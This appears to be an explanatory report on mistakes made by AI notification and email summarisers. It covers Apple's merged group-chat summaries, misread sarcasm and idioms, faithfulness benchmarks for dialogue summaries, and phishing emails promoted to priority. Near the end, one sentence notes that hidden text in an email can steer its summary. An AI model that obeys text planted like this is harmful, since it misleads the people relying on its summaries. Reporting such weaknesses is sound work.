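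TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) compared The Verge's collection of mistakes to the "auto-correct fails" people used to share. Those were funny too, and they didn't show how often autocorrect got a word wrong. One difference TidBITS noted is that a person typing can change an autocorrected word back. People who send a message normally don't see the summary, so they can't correct it.

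Favourable accounts are no more representative. Reece (2024) liked the summaries enough to keep them on, although he thought they had problems when they condensed several notifications into a few words each. Chris Hubbs replied that he kept them because their unintentional absurdity made him laugh at least two or three times a week. Hubbs gives a rate, but it is his own estimate of how often he laughs, and he didn't mention how many summaries he got. Apple's own tests are much better evidence of how often the summaries go wrong.

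Some errors also never appear in screenshots. A person who trusts a wrong summary and never opens the message has no reason to take a screenshot. A summary that gets the time of a dinner wrong by an hour isn't funny enough to share, and one that makes a friend sound colder than they were might not look like a mistake. Some people who receive a false report about a dying relative will post about it on Reddit, but others will surely keep it to themselves.

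Privacy also makes published screenshots hard to check. Spreen paraphrased his girlfriend's texts, and Techzim withheld the name in the obituary summary. One Foot Tsunami could post both the summary and the original text because the original was a receipt for a used book.

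## Several messages merged into one line

To summarise a stack of messages, a model has to work out what each one means and how they relate. Android Authority's *Apple's notification summaries are the worst game of telephone ever* (2025) describes Apple's model failing at this even in a two-person chat that lasted about five minutes.

The writer sent a friend a clip of the soccer player Trinity Rodman talking about her relationship, or lack of one, with her father, the former basketball player Dennis Rodman. The friend replied that Trinity looked surprisingly like the actor Zendaya in that setting. The iPhone's summary was "Trinity Rodman appeared on podcast; surprised to learn he is Zendaya's dad."

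### How Zendaya got a new father

Most of the details in this summary come from the chat. Trinity Rodman, the podcast and the father are from the clip, and Zendaya is from the friend's reply. "Surprised" probably comes from the reply too, since the friend found the likeness surprising.

The model joined the pieces incorrectly. Trinity is Dennis Rodman's daughter, and she looks like Zendaya. Replacing Trinity with Zendaya in the first fact would make Dennis Rodman Zendaya's father. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error "wrong linking", in which everything in the summary appears in the conversation but the summary connects the wrong things.

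The pronoun "he" makes the summary worse because it most likely refers to Dennis Rodman, whom the summary never names. The only person named before "he" is Trinity Rodman, so the line literally means that she is Zendaya's dad. "Surprised to learn" has no subject, so a reader will probably assume Trinity was surprised. The summary also omits the friend whose opinion it reports.

This reconstruction is a guess, because Android Authority paraphrases the messages. Phones also notify people only about messages they receive, so the model may have had just the friend's half of the chat and had to infer who everyone was from those replies. Still, "Says Trinity Rodman looked like Zendaya on podcast" would have been a faithful summary in only eight words.

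### Five messages from three people

Group chats are also difficult because several people are speaking. Suppose someone has five unread messages about a dinner with friends. Maya writes, "I've booked a table for 7 on Saturday." Tom answers, "I've had a fever since last night but I'll be fine by then." Ruth writes, "I can't make Saturday after all, I have to work." Maya, who was still typing her reply to Tom, writes, "Oh no, poor you! Get some rest." Tom replies, "Thanks, going back to bed."

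The phone might summarise all this as "Tom has fever, can't make Saturday's dinner at 7." The line is fluent, plausible and mostly true, but it attributes Ruth's cancellation to Tom, who is still coming. Since it doesn't mention Ruth, the reader will go on expecting her.

A model writes a summary word by word rather than in separate stages, but the error is easier to understand if we look at the model's difficulties one at a time.

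The shared topic is one of them. In its leaked instructions for stacks, Apple asked the model for the topic that the notifications had in common, which here is Saturday's dinner. The fever and the cancellation both concern that dinner, so they look like parts of one story. If Ruth had cancelled a dentist's appointment instead, the model would have had less basis for connecting it with Tom's fever.

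Pronouns can also cause errors. Maya, Tom and Ruth all write "I", each referring to themselves. To turn "I can't make Saturday" into a statement about Ruth, the model has to link the message to her. If it doesn't link each message to the right sender, the summary can attribute two people's news to one person.

Replies don't always follow the message they answer. Maya's "poor you" comes straight after Ruth's cancellation, so someone reading in order might think Ruth was ill. Only Tom's thanks shows that Maya was talking to him. A model that links Maya's reply to Ruth could produce the summary "Ruth ill, can't make Saturday", when Tom was the one who was ill.

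The ten-word limit adds to the risk because it makes it easy to cut Tom's "but I'll be fine by then", the only words that show he is still coming. Ill people often cancel dinners, so once the summary begins "Tom has fever", the model may also continue with "can't make Saturday", even though the messages say otherwise.

Leaving out names can also mislead readers, even when every clause is true. Most readers of "Has fever; can't make Saturday; dinner at 7" would assume that the person with the fever is the one who can't come, even if the messages are about different people. A single sender's name in the heading could supply the missing subject, but a group chat's heading usually shows the group's name instead.

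A faithful summary fits the ten-word limit exactly: "Saturday at 7: Ruth can't come; Tom ill but coming." If a fourth friend had written to say she would be late, the summary would have had to leave something out.

### Semicolons between unrelated items

Unrelated messages are less likely to merge into one false story, but punctuation can still suggest a connection. Davis received the summary "Apple reports fourth quarter results; WGA invites to view MY OLD ASS." It covered an email about Apple's finances and an invitation from the Writers Guild of America to a screening of the film *My Old Ass*. He wrote that he might have been very confused if he weren't used to getting emails about screenings.

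Writers normally use a semicolon to join clauses that belong together. In "The car broke down; we took the train", the reader infers that the breakdown was the reason for taking the train. When a summary puts a semicolon between two unrelated emails, readers may look for a connection that isn't there. The summary that the BBC complained about also joined three separate news stories.

Another of Davis's examples joined three items with semicolons: news about a Microsoft gender classifier, the clause "Experian alerts new Sex Offender" and a TurboTax reminder to file by 31 October. Davis joked that he wanted to know what he was supposed to file. Each clause names its own sender, so the summary doesn't attribute one company's action to another. But shortening the middle clause removed a word, so the clause reads as if Experian, a credit-reporting company, had alerted the sex offender rather than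 told Davis about one.

Semicolons are riskiest when the clause that follows has no subject, as in "surprised to learn he is Zendaya's dad". The reader has to take the subject from the previous clause, and it may be the wrong one. This is an inference from how people ordinarily use semicolons, not a finding from an experiment with readers of notifications. A line break between unrelated items would avoid the problem without adding words, though it would take up some space on the screen.

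### Why garage-door alerts work

Davis was happier with how his iPhone summarized alerts from his garage door, in lines such as "Garage changed status multiple times; recently closed." The wording varied. When he wrote about the summaries in November 2024, they had always been right about whether the door had last opened or closed, though he still checked the camera sometimes.

This stack has almost none of the features that make Maya's group chat hard to summarize. All the alerts come from one device and use the same few phrases. They contain no pronouns, and none is a reply to another. Each new alert also makes the previous one out of date, so the reader needs only the last one, and it wouldn't matter if the model miscounted how often the door had opened.

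The success is therefore weak evidence that the model understands conversations, because a simple program could do the same job by showing the latest alert and the number of earlier ones.

Merging alerts from several devices can still mislead. The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, got the summary "Multiple people at Front Door, Back Door and Driveway" for alerts from his Ring security cameras, and described it as a "straight-up home invasion". Davis doesn't reproduce the original alerts, but security cameras typically send one each time they detect someone, so a few callers over an afternoon, or one person walking round the house, could have produced the same line. An alert that the garage door has closed replaces the earlier one that it was open, but each sighting of a person remains a separate event. The summary left out the times, which made these events look simultaneous.

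### How often models get conversations wrong

Before Apple released its summaries, researchers had found that language models made more mistakes with conversations than with news. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), two linguists checked summaries of everyday dialogues and marked any passage that the dialogue contradicted or didn't support. About 23% of the summaries by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, contained at least one such passage. In an earlier study of news summaries, the rate for GPT-3 was below 5%.

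Around 38% of the language models' errors were plausible conclusions that nobody in the conversation had stated, which the study calls circumstantial inferences. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about which of them will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". He probably is, but neither of them says so. Ferracane and her colleagues accept that such guesses can be reasonable in casual chat, but they are more worried about a summary that says a patient has diabetes because the conversation was about blood sugar.

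Apple's summariser was much less accurate when two of the Android Authority writer's colleagues discussed how to become organ donors and why donors should list an emergency contact. The summary mentioned the emergency contact but said the conversation was about abortion, a word neither of them had used.

Ferracane and colleagues also looked at errors about who or what a word refers to. In an older, specialised summariser called BART, 95% of these were mistakes about what a pronoun or noun stood for, and only 5% credited something to the wrong source. In the newer language models, misattributions made up 58%. These figures are shares of one type of error, so they don't show how often a summary names the wrong person. (When the grammar leaves a pronoun open, a model may also fall back on stereotypes, which AI Forensics tested in Apple's model.)

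More recent models still have these problems. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 English conversations, ranging from casual chats to business meetings. Each model received the same instruction to summarise the conversation. A separate model then split the summaries into single facts and checked each one against the original conversation.

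The study measures faithfulness as the share of a summary's facts that the conversation supports. The false summary of Maya's chat contains roughly three facts: Tom has a fever, Tom isn't coming, and dinner is on Saturday at 7. The messages support two of them, so the summary would score 67%. Completeness is the share of the conversation's key facts that the summary includes.

The everyday chats averaged 215 tokens, but most models' summaries of them were less faithful than their summaries of medical consultations, interviews and meetings that were at least five times as long. The table shows some models' scores on these chats. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

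| Model | Parameters | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not published | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 92.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not published | 92.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | not published | 89.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3 (largest) | 235 billion | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 (medium) | 14 billion | 90.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 (small) | 8 billion | 90.2% | 66.6% |

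The three Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, give the clearest comparison of sizes. The smallest was only 1.5 percentage points less faithful than the largest, but 7.5 points less complete. Making a model smaller seems to cause more omissions than inventions, at least within this range. Smaller models don't always do worse, since GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1 on both measures.

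The 90.2% faithfulness rate applies to each fact, so a summary containing three facts would have about a 27% chance of including at least one unsupported fact, if the errors were independent. At GPT-5's rate, the chance would be about 19%.

These scores can't predict how well Apple's summariser performs. Its on-device model had about three billion parameters at launch, fewer than any model of publicly known size in the study, but it was specially trained for the task. Zhou's chats had about two speakers on average, and the summaries had no length limit. The checker also made mistakes. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments was 87%, where guessing would score 50%.

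The human-written summaries that came with the chats averaged around 40 tokens and scored 84.9% for faithfulness, lower than any of the 28 models. Zhou and colleagues describe many such summaries as "overly compressed". People may also lose accuracy when they condense a conversation into two sentences, or the checker may handle terse writing badly.

*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) covers models smaller than Apple's, though it doesn't test them specifically on conversations. Summaries from the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters contained more invented information than those from larger versions. Smaller versions were also worse at keeping to a 100-word limit.

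*SAUCE* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, was less faithful than a version distilled down to 14 billion parameters. The paper suggests that the smaller model was more likely to quote directly from the conversation because it was less able to interpret what was said. Similarly, in *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), the model that wrote the best dialogue summaries overall also frequently inferred extra information.

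Having a model reason step by step before it writes doesn't reliably help either. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Not?* that reasoning models often wrote longer and less accurate dialogue summaries than ordinary models. In Zhou's tests, reasoning made summaries more complete but no more faithful.

None of these results separately measures the error in Maya's group chat, where the summary attributes one person's action to another. The closest comes from Ramnath and colleagues, who had people check 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. About 70% contained at least one error that added or distorted information, and 24% had an error involving speakers or turns. Those errors include putting turns in the wrong order as well as naming the wrong speaker, so at most 24% of the summaries misattributed a statement.

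This count is strict because a single small slip was enough to count a summary of up to nine sentences. But the conversations were easier to summarize than a group chat in one respect, since each had only two speakers with very different roles.

Keeping track of a whole group appears to be harder. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that store information from long workplace conversations and answer questions about it later. The paper points out that the same sentence can mean different things depending on who in the group wrote it. The best system answered 46% of the questions correctly, and an ordinary keyword search answered 43%. The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only questions that a competent baseline system had failed to answer. The conversations were also synthetic and much longer than a stack of notifications.

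### One line per sender

The phone could summarise each person's messages separately. For the dinner, it might show "Maya: table for 7 on Saturday", "Tom: feverish but coming" and "Ruth: can't come, working" on three lines. Ordinary software could add the names, because the messaging app already records who sent each message. If the model received only one person's messages at a time, it couldn't attribute Ruth's cancellation to Tom.

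Researchers call a similar task role-oriented summarisation. Jin and colleagues included it in their tests, using Chinese customer-service conversations that came with a summary of the whole exchange and one for each speaker. The overall summaries averaged 83 tokens, and the customer and agent summaries averaged 37 and 48, or 85 together, so splitting the summary by speaker added almost no length. In a chat with eight people, though, a summary split this way would take up to eight lines on the phone.

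Separating the senders also removes context. Tom's "Thanks, going back to bed" makes little sense without Maya's message, and readers can't tell from "Oh no, poor you!" who is unwell. The model could read the whole chat and then write one line for each person, but it could mix them up again.

A merged summary might also make everyone sound the same. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when several people discussed one topic, its summariser tended to write generic lines that hid the differences between speakers. The researchers changed the prompt to ask for more specific words and to discourage near-identical summaries.

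Giving each sender a separate line wouldn't have prevented the error in the Zendaya summary, because the friend was the only other person in the chat. The model mixed up the people the two were discussing.

### Keeping the names

A simpler rule would be to give every clause a named subject. This would rule out lines like "Has fever; can't make Saturday", and it would have replaced "he" with a name in the summary about Zendaya's dad. "Dennis Rodman is Zendaya's dad" is still false, but a reader can spot the mistake more easily.

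The rule makes summaries longer, and it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right name. The summary "Tom has fever, can't make Saturday's dinner at 7" already names its subject. A program could check that every name in the summary also appears in the messages, but Tom's name would pass that check.

A second model could check who did what, but even large models aren't very good at this. When Ramnath and colleagues asked models to find summaries that misattributed a statement, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73%, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached only 59%. For wrong linking, as in the Zendaya example, GPT-5 scored 69% and the other three models scored between 53% and 58%. A checker small enough for a phone would probably do worse, and it would also reject some good summaries.

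### Declining to merge

The phone could also show the messages without summarising them, as Apple's software already allows in some cases. The prompt reprinted in Kowatek's *Apple Intelligence notification summaries are honestly pretty bad* includes an instruction not to summarise messages with sexual, violent or hateful content, or content about self-harm. Apple could add a rule against merging messages when a stack is short and has several senders, since reading all five messages about the dinner would take only a few seconds.

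Instead of a summary, the phone could show one message in full, with its sender's name and a note that there are four more. Like the old previews, this wouldn't misattribute anything, but the phone would have to show the right message. The latest one, Tom's "Thanks, going back to bed", is almost useless on its own, while Ruth's cancellation changes the plan. A model could choose which message to show. If it chose badly, the notification would leave out important news, but it wouldn't contain anything the model had made up.

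Leaving messages unmerged helps least with long stacks, which are the ones people most want summarised. The Android Authority writer was in a group chat with other technology journalists at the CES trade show in Las Vegas and wanted to know where everyone was. Summaries of up to 100 messages sometimes included a useful location, but more often contained something like "Analysts are insufferable", which made sense only later, when read as part of a much funnier conversation. Showing only one message out of 100 would hardly have been more useful.

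For chats like this, the phone could divide the messages by topic before summarising them. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of research on group conversations, describes this approach for long dialogues. One line could then cover lunch and another the meeting places. But the phone would have to sort overlapping conversations correctly, and a message in the wrong group could produce the same kind of false connection.

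The Android Authority writer chose a less technical solution, keeping summaries for the Messages app, where they could usually keep up with the conversations anyway, and going back to ordinary notifications for everything else.

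## Sarcasm, idioms, emoji and private jokes

AI summaries can also misreport a single sentence from one person. In October 2024, a woman texted her son, "That hike almost killed me!" His iPhone summarised this as an "attempted suicide".

The son (@AndrewSchmidtFC on X) posted about it on 25 October, three days before the public release, so he must have been using a test version. TechSpot reprinted his post, which quotes his mother's text. The Verge's *Apple's AI summary mangled a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione* (2024) and a later TechSpot article both give the two words from the summary. According to TrendWatching's *Apple's AI summaries*, a moment of shock gave way to laughter, and the post had over 13 million impressions.

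Even taken literally, the text says only that a hike nearly killed her, as a fall or heatstroke might. The summary turned this into a suicide attempt by adding an intention to die. The model may have inferred intent because the only cause mentioned was something she had chosen to do, and "attempted" preserves the sense of "almost". This is a guess, and the model may have had other text as input, since the phone normally didn't summarize short messages.

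The leaked prompt for messages includes an instruction not to summarise self-harm content. If the model interpreted the mother's text as describing a suicide attempt, it should have written nothing. Perhaps Apple had changed the prompt by October, or the model didn't follow it. The model may also never have classified her text as self-harm content, and produced the phrase only while shortening it. A simple program could have hidden the summary by checking for the word "suicide" in summaries whose source text doesn't contain it. This check would sometimes hide a correct summary, but the phone would then show the original message.

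Gadget Hacks lists another text containing "killed" among those that Apple's summariser misread. The text, "Nikki Glaser killed as host of the Golden Globes", praised the comedian's performance. In the trainer case, the literal reading was impossible because a person who has been killed can't text anyone about it. The summary made the trainer the victim, which removed that contradiction, so a reader could believe it.

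### What a short summary leaves out

Figures of speech usually come with a cue that rules out the literal reading, such as an exclamation mark, an emoji, a small word, or something the reader knows about the sender. The four examples below are invented, including the summaries, which show what a model might write in ten words or fewer.

| Kind | Source text | Likely summary | Lost cue |
|---|---|---|---|
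| Sarcasm | "They've moved the deadline to Monday. I just love spending weekends at the office." | "Deadline now Monday; loves spending weekends at office." | The word "just", and the sender's usual opinion of working weekends |
| Slang | "Nan spent all of lunch spilling the tea about Uncle Rob." | "Nan spilled tea on Uncle Rob at lunch." | The word "about", which shows that "tea" means gossip |
| Emoji | "You ate my last slice of cake?? Never speaking to you again 😂" | "Upset about cake; never speaking to you again." | The laughing emoji |
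| Running joke | "Gerald died again. Found him under the sofa." | "Gerald found dead under the sofa." | The word "again", and the fact that Gerald is a robot vacuum cleaner |

In each case, the summary keeps most of the nouns and verbs and drops what looks like decoration. That works for a delivery notice, but in a joke the dropped parts tell the reader how to take the rest. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), which classifies problems in summaries, calls this kind of omission error "decontextualization". Its examples include presenting a hypothetical scenario as fact.

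The style of the summary makes the problem worse. When "That hike almost killed me!" becomes "attempted suicide", a casual message takes on the tone of a police report. People seldom joke in that tone, so a reader has little reason to suspect that the original was a joke.

This may be why several writers found that the feature worked better on email than on casual texts. Creative Bloq's *Is it weird that I love Apple's hilariously cryptic AI notifications?* blamed the missing context of "human sarcasm, jokes and slang". The article reposted by Kowatek points out that the emails the feature summarised well tended to have one topic and a specific request, surrounded by pleasantries the reader could skip. In a text between friends, the pleasantries may be the whole message. These are impressions, but they agree with Apple's tests, in which message summaries did worse than email summaries.

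### How well models recognise sarcasm

Researchers usually test sarcasm detection by asking a model whether a piece of text is sarcastic. Most of the standard tests leave out the surrounding conversation. *RAM-SD* (2026) uses four common collections of examples, and only the one taken from TV shows includes any context. The other three contain standalone political arguments and Twitter posts.

A speaker's tone of voice is one of the strongest cues to sarcasm. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) used separate models to process the words, sound and video of spoken lines in English and Chinese. It reports F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged lines that were sarcastic with the share of sarcastic lines that the system found. The system scored 73.3 on one dataset and 74.7 on the other with words, sound and video together, but 64.6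 and 67.4 without the sound.

A text message has no sound, so its writer has to convey tone through punctuation, capitals or emoji, and much can depend on a single emoji. People speaking aloud don't need to add written cues, so the scores without sound are a slightly unfair guide to text messages.

A model that recognises sarcasm may still misread the sender's mood. *Sarc7* (2025) tested how well models sort sarcastic lines into seven types, including self-deprecating, deadpan, polite and raging. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.37, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.14. A notification summary doesn't need to separate all seven overlapping types, but one that presents a friend's self-mockery as anger still gets the mood wrong.

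Accuracy also depends on the variety of English. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), describes a benchmark, BESSTIE, on which models did worse with "outer-circle" English, spoken in countries such as India, than with "inner-circle" English, spoken in countries such as Britain and Australia. The drop was largest for sarcasm. If Apple's model has the same weakness, it will misread jokes more often for some groups of users than for others, and an average error rate would not show the difference.

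A small model isn't necessarily at a disadvantage if its makers train it for the job. *Small Wins Big* (2026) found that small specialised models were better at detecting sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English than four general-purpose models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The general models labelled each sentence without examples or context. Apple's summariser is also small and specialised, but for summarising, and Apple hasn't said whether its training examples included sarcasm.

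### Idioms, slang and emoji

The hike case looks like a model taking words too literally, which is a known tendency. *(RSA)^2* (2025) tests for it with 50 short scenarios in which a speaker is ironic and 50 altered versions in which the speaker means the same words literally. The model chooses between four meanings. For example, a guest might look at a burnt dinner and say, "You should open a restaurant." The options might be that the cook is talented, that the dinner is terrible, that the guest wants to eat at a restaurant, and that the bus is late. The second is correct, and the third is there to catch a model that only matches words.

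The paper describes language models as biased towards literal meanings and towards options that repeat the speaker's words. Its method, which adds a mathematical model of how speakers use devices such as irony, reduced these biases only "to a certain extent". The bias towards repeated words is a particular risk in summarising, where reusing the sender's words is usually right.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, traced how models process idioms internally. Early parts of a model retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. If the sentence has already given a clue, the model uses it from the first layer. But a separate pathway still favours the literal meaning, so both remain available until the end. A model can therefore retrieve the right meaning of an idiom and still have the wrong one available when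 it starts writing.

Training a model to favour figurative readings wouldn't solve the problem, because some models already lean that way. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested models on the meanings of idioms in 18 languages and dialects, without giving any context. The models systematically preferred either literal or figurative meanings. Those that leaned towards figurative meanings were generally better at questions where that meaning was correct, but the model that did best on literal meanings, Mixtral, had almost no preference. To take an invented English example, a model that leans figurative could summarise "Dad kicked the bucket and now there's paint all over the hall" as "Dad died; paint in hall", which is at least as bad as the hike summary.

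Model size seems to matter more for metaphor and slang than for sarcasm. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) asked models whether one sentence followed from another when one of them contained a metaphor, the same kind of entailment question that Apple used to filter its training data. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller models did little better than chance. A few examples easily improved their results, which suggests that a well-trained adapter could help too. But for all the models, sentence length and shared words affected the results more than the metaphors did, so a high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model understands metaphor.

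Slang is harder to teach to a model than metaphor, possibly because metaphors follow general patterns, while slang is largely vocabulary that a model needs to have seen in training. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently beat the Llama models, including one with eight billion parameters. Extra training on slang brought the Llama models little or no improvement on two of the three tasks. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) supports this explanation, because models were markedly worse at defining buzzwords they hadn't seen in training, although larger models in the same family were better at working them out. New slang appears constantly, and a model stored on a phone learns none of it until the phone's maker updates the model.

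A list of emoji meanings can't always show which one the sender intended, because that can depend on context. *EMODIS* (2025), a test of emoji understanding, includes a sentence in which a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. In one version, added context says the news was shocking, so the emoji means a bombshell. In another, people were discussing military action, so it means an actual bomb. The researchers designed every question to be unanswerable from the sentence alone, and paired the contexts so that a model that gives the same answer in both is wrong half the time. An iPhone that summarises one unread message without the earlier conversation has much the same limitation as a model that sees only the sentence.

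### Understanding a joke and still reporting it as fact

A summary can misreport a joke because the model didn't recognise it, or because the model recognised it but reported it literally anyway. Both errors produce the same summary. In the invented message about the deadline, the model might have taken the sarcasm literally. Or it might have detected the sarcasm but still copied "love spending weekends at the office" because it was instructed to condense the message.

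One way to tell these apart would be to give the same model the same message and ask, "Does the sender enjoy working weekends?" If it answers no but its summary still contains "loves", the error lies in how it wrote the summary. However, the question itself might prompt the model to notice the sarcasm. Sarcasm tests measure only recognition, so none of the scores above shows how often summaries report jokes as facts.

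The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model that doesn't recognise jokes needs better training, more context or more parameters, while one that recognises them but reports them literally might only need different instructions or examples of how to handle a joke.

*Reading with Intent* (2025) provides some evidence that models can learn this second skill. In the study, language models rewrote sarcastic passages in a neutral tone, and other models answered questions using the rewritten versions. When the sarcastic passages were factually accurate, neutral rewriting raised the answering models' accuracy by 2.8% on average, back to its level on the original passages without sarcasm. A model trained specifically to rewrite tone also preserved the information better than an ordinary one. However, the sarcasm in those passages only obscured the facts, whereas it may be the main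 thing a friend's text is meant to convey.

Exaggeration works the same way. The mother's text says that she went on a hike and conveys a feeling about it, which a model has to infer to summarise the text well. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tested this with prices. The models read an item's real price and the price a speaker gave, then estimated how likely it was that the speaker found the item strikingly expensive. In an earlier experiment, people thought this more likely when the speaker exaggerated than when the speaker gave the true price. The language models didn't make the same distinction. GPT-4o-mini generally overestimated the likelihood and gave almost the same estimates for exaggerated and accurate prices.

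There are at least two safe ways to summarise the mother's text. "Exhausted by hike" translates the exaggeration, which works if the model has interpreted it correctly. "Says hike 'almost killed' her" keeps her words so her son can judge them for himself, and is the better choice when the model's interpretation is uncertain. Copying worked for an email Davis received from the satirical newspaper The Onion while collecting examples. The summary repeated the headline almost exactly, and anyone who saw the sender would know to read it as satire.

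Figures of speech that a summary copies from a message are harder to check automatically. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* lists highly figurative language among the things that can make a summary's accuracy hard to judge. A filter that rejects anything it can't verify might discard the quotation and keep a plainly worded but wrong paraphrase.

### What a larger model still can't know

Larger models already handle much of this. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested two models on queer slang and found that they often gave the ordinary meaning of a word such as "bear" without context, but usually gave the intended meaning with a sentence of context. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" on its own, but both could when given a sentence containing it.

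Several of the poorer results above come from models that were already old in 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and newer ones probably do better. Apple has also replaced its on-device model since the hike summary. "Almost killed me" is so common that a good current model should rarely misread it. Such a model should also rarely misread the invented messages about the deadline, the tea and the cake, because each contains enough clues to rule out the literal reading.

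The message about Gerald is different because nothing in it shows who or what Gerald is. A capable model could infer that this isn't a literal death, since nobody dies twice, and avoid announcing one. But Gerald might be a vacuum cleaner, a houseplant or a character in a video game, and even a larger model could only guess which or leave the sentence as it is.

Messages that could be either serious or a joke are the hardest to summarize. "I can't do this any more" might come from a colleague who writes it every Monday about spreadsheets, or from a friend who never complains. Only someone who knows the sender can tell how worried to be. An emoji doesn't always help, since some people add a laughing face even to bad news.

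Apple could reduce false alarms by telling the model to treat dark remarks as exaggeration, but the summaries would then sometimes present a plea for help as a complaint about work, which is a more dangerous error. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) cites research showing that people with suicidal thoughts often express them indirectly or in metaphors. The eight models it tested had significant difficulty recognising such messages.

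For a remark like this, the phone should show the sender's own words. The mother's text was five words long, half the length the leaked prompt allowed for a summary, and her son knew how she talked.

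## Email summaries and scam messages

Most emails are longer than text messages, so a good summary saves more reading. Most are also more formal, and they usually have a single author. Email summaries did better than message summaries in Apple's own tests.

People get bills, bookings and receipts by email, and a summary with one wrong figure or date can cost them money. They also get scams, and a more accurate summariser wouldn't protect them from those, because an accurate summary of a scam repeats the scammer's lie.

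### Summaries in Apple Mail and Gmail

Apple says in its Mail guide for the Mac that a short summary appears under each unread email, while Gadget Hacks says the iPhone summarises longer emails and threads. The sender's name and the subject line stay visible above the summary. Users can also open an email and ask for a summary of the whole thread, or change a setting to show the email's first lines instead of the summary.

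Replacing those lines affects senders too. Marketing companies often write a "pre-header", short text meant to appear as the inbox preview. In *Apple Mail, Pre-header, Apple Intelligence* (2025), a post on Apple's developer forum, one such company complained that Apple's summaries had made its pre-headers obsolete and asked whether a sender could opt out.

Apple Mail also has a Priority Messages section at the top of the inbox. Apple gives a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass as examples of what belongs there.

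Gmail users originally had to tap "Summarize this email" to get a summary. In May 2025, Google Workspace's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) announced that cards would appear automatically on phones when "a summary is helpful", such as on long threads. The cards were available only for emails in English, and mainly to paying customers. Gmail updates the card as replies arrive.

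Gmail's summary card appears above the opened email, so a reader can scroll down to check it against the message, while Apple's summary appears in the inbox, where people decide whether to open the email.

Michaels, in *My Apple Mail inbox is a mess*, called Apple's email summaries one of the more polished Apple Intelligence features, although the ones in the inbox were too often cut off. *Beta for Apple Intelligence in Apple Mail* (2024), a developer's blog post, asked which emails were too important to skip but unimportant enough to trust to a summary. A commenter suggested newsletters and marketing, which seems right because their details rarely matter.

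### Scams at the top of the inbox

In August 2024, Cabel Sasser, co-founder of the software company Panic, was testing Apple Intelligence when it marked a phishing email as "Priority" and moved it to the top of his inbox. In phishing, a scammer poses as a trusted organisation to get passwords or money. According to Cybernews' *Apple Intelligence is “a boomer dad” that reportedly prioritizes phishing emails* (2024), the email came from an address at msnbilling.co.in and urged Sasser to renew a subscription before 4 August. A Reddit user had the same experience with an email supposedly from Xfinity, an American internet provider, which threatened to suspend the user's account over a billing problem.

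Sasser filed a bug report. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) urged Apple to fix the flaw before the public release. One Reddit user pointed out that betas exist to find such mistakes. That was a fair defence at the time, but the problem continued after the beta ended.

Apple Intelligence became available in Australian English in December 2024. The following month, Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) described a man it called Steve, whose iPhone had summarised and prioritised a fake email about his taxes. The notification began "Income Tax 751.23 AUD for the period Nov – Dec 2024" and described this as "pending preparation for Lodgement". Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, had posted a similar alert that presented a scam email as a security matter. Another person shared Apple's summary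 of a text supposedly from the US Postal Service.

In February 2025, an iPhone owner wrote on Apple's support forum that three of the four emails in their priority section were phishing (*Apple “Intelligence” is promoting phishing attempts in Priority in Apple Mail*, 2025). They could find no way to remove them and worried that their elderly parents might believe such emails. Another user, who wasn't Australian and didn't live in Australia, replied that they'd had one in the name of Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, about keeping up their pension payments.

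These reports show that the fault reached the public, but not how common it was. None of these users reported losing money.

The likely cause is how Apple defines priority. Apple says on its product page that the feature prioritizes "time-sensitive messages", such as an invitation with a deadline that day. Scammers invent deadlines so that victims act before checking. Sasser's email gave a fixed date for renewing a subscription, so it fits Apple's description well.

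Joshua Bartolomie of the security company Cofense told Cybernews that Apple's software seemed to analyze only the text, including its urgency, tone and grammar, and not signs of a forged sender. He inferred this from the results, and Apple hasn't confirmed it. If he is right, a scammer can get an email labeled as a priority just by making it sound urgent. Security researchers have also shown that text hidden in an email can influence its summary.

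### Losing the warning signs

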